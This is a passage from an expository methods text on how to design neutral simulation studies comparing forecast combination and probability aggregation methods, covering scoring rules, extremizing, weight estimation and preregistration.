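### A parallel design for probabilities

For probabilities, $T$ is the number of resolved questions, and the most important factor is why the forecasters disagree. Metaculus' simulation adds independent noise to the true log-odds, and a study that used only this process would favour averaged log-odds. The design therefore needs at least three processes:

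- independent noise around a common probability
- separate clues that each forecaster uses correctly
- a mixture of clues and noise

The simulation should also vary the base rate, how much information the forecasters share and how underconfident they are. In half the scenarios, the underconfidence should disappear partway through the record, because a fitted correction would then be too strong.

The study would compare averaged probabilities, the median, averaged log-odds, a fixed extremizing factor, an extremizing factor fitted to past questions, and learned weights. It should report the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

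The simulation again needs no final outcome. If the true probability is $p$ and the method says $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

With $p=0.7$ and $q=0.6$, the method's error adds 0.01 to the expected score. The score on a single drawn outcome has a standard deviation of 0.092, about nine times the size of that error's contribution. When forecasters have different clues, $p$ is the probability given all the clues, which the researcher can calculate.

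Short records can again make a method fail, because the fitted extremizing factor is infinite after a perfect record. In the earlier simplified case, 28 per cent of records with ten questions are perfect. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, warn that dropping failed repetitions can bias a comparison in favour of the method that failed. Capping the factor at a value chosen before the simulation starts would keep those records in the study.

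### The winner depends on the grid

For two forecasts, exact formulas give part of the answer. The table shows the MSE of the combination with estimated optimal weights divided by the MSE of the simple average, with twenty outcomes and normal, unbiased and stable forecast errors.

| Variance ratio | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1.44 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
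| 4 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The nine ratios average 0.85, which seems to favour estimated weights. Without the bottom row, the mean ratio is 1.02, which favours the simple average. Both figures are correct, but each depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researcher included. Bartoš and colleagues raise this problem with overall rankings, and say that usually no single method is best. They think a benchmark should rule out clearly poor methods and help people choose among the rest.

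They also separate the features a user can observe from those that remain unknown. The inflation forecaster knows $T$ and $m$ and has some evidence about the variance ratio. With twenty outcomes and a correlation of 0.5, a true ratio of 1.44 is less than one standard error from equality on a logarithmic scale, while a ratio of 4 is more than three standard errors away. The forecaster could usually tell the bottom row from the top row, but not the middle row from the top. Confusing the top two rows matters little unless the correlation is high.

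### Fitting the design to real forecast errors

Real forecasts can show which simulated scenarios should get the most weight. Morris and colleagues found that 69 of the 97 studies that simulated from a parametric model based none of the parameter values on data. The most careful study in their sample based its design on 14,886 published meta-analyses. Forecasting surveys could similarly supply error variances, correlations and biases for simulations of forecast combination.

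Copying estimated covariances into a simulation would favour estimated weights. Suppose equal weights are truly optimal for five forecasters with forty shared outcomes. By chance, fitted weights reduce the MSE on that record by about 10 per cent. A simulation that treated the estimated covariances as the truth would put the simple average about 11 per cent above the optimum and show estimated weights overtaking it after about 41 outcomes, although in fact they never would. Morris and colleagues warn of a similar error when researchers resample from a single data set, which gives results for an imaginary population with exactly that data set's features. It would be better to pull the estimated covariances towards a common pattern before simulating, and to keep scenarios in which equal weights are optimal.

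### Who should run the study?

Researchers who propose a method usually also design the simulation that tests it, and their design choices can make the method look better than it is. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) demonstrate this in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented a prediction method that they expected to have no advantage and tested it under a preregistered plan. It performed almost identically to the elastic net, the established method it was based on. They then changed the data-generating process, removed the elastic net from the comparison and reported only the conditions with few events per predictor. Each change had a plausible justification, but together they made the invented method look better than its remaining competitors.

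Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, examined 55 articles that compared classification methods on real data. None of the 43 that introduced a new method found that it performed worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of those found no clear winner. Boulesteix and colleagues call for neutral comparison studies, which have comparison as their main purpose, are written by people with no strong stake in any of the methods, and choose their data, methods and criteria on a rational basis.

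To compare forecast combination methods neutrally, researchers would need to tune every method with equal care. They could also invite the inventors of AFTER, subset averaging and shrinkage methods to check how the study uses them. Bartoš and colleagues go further and propose a shared, continually updated set of simulations. Anyone with a new method would run it on the existing scenarios, and other researchers could add scenarios and test all the earlier methods on them.

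Researchers should publish the grid, the methods' settings, the treatment of failures and the measures before starting the main simulation. Metaculus gives the same advice for tournaments, because someone who knows the results can usually find a scoring rule that supports their preferred conclusion. Registering a plan protects a simulation less than it protects a clinical trial, since a researcher can privately run the simulation many times and then register the version that worked. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest hiding the methods' names during the analysis or having one team generate the data and another analyse it.
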